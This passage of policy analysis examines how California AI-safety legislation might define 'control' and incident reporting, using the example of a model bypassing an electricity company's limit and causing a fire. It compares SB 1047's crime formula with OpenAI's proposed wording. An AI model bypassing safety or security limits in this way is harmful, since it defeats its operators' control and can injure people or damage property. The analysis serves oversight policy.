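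If the legislature specified that "control" includes any technical limit that a developer or user places on a model, the electricity company's limit would qualify, and the developer would have to include this sort of fire in its assessment of catastrophic risk. It still would not have to report the fire, because nobody was injured. A definition this broad would also cover a limit on the length of an answer. This breadth would do little harm in the definition of catastrophic risk, where the thresholds screen out trivial cases, but it would be a serious problem if the legislature used the same definition for incident reports and removed the injury condition.

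Legislators could replace the list of four crimes with SB 1047's formula, which covered any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Recklessly causing a fire is a crime in California, so such a fire could count as a catastrophic risk however a court interpreted "control". But this would create more uncertainty about the mental element. A developer would have to imagine a human doing what its model might do, then compare the result with hundreds of offences instead of four. Adding a few crimes that could involve destroying a port or killing many people, such as arson and manslaughter, would be simpler.

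OpenAI's proposed wording would not cover the fire at all, since the model bypassed no security controls and took no confidential information.

A combination would work better than any single change. The legislature could define control to include safety and security limits, and require a prompt report whenever a model bypassed one of those limits and caused, or could easily have caused, an injury or more than $100,000 of damage. The fire would qualify on both counts. Developers could list lesser escapes in the summaries they already send the state about every three months, which would have to be expanded to cover events as well as assessments. Companies would still argue about what "could easily" have happened, and the $100,000 figure would be arbitrary. The public would not learn of the lesser escapes unless legislators also changed the rule that keeps those summaries confidential.
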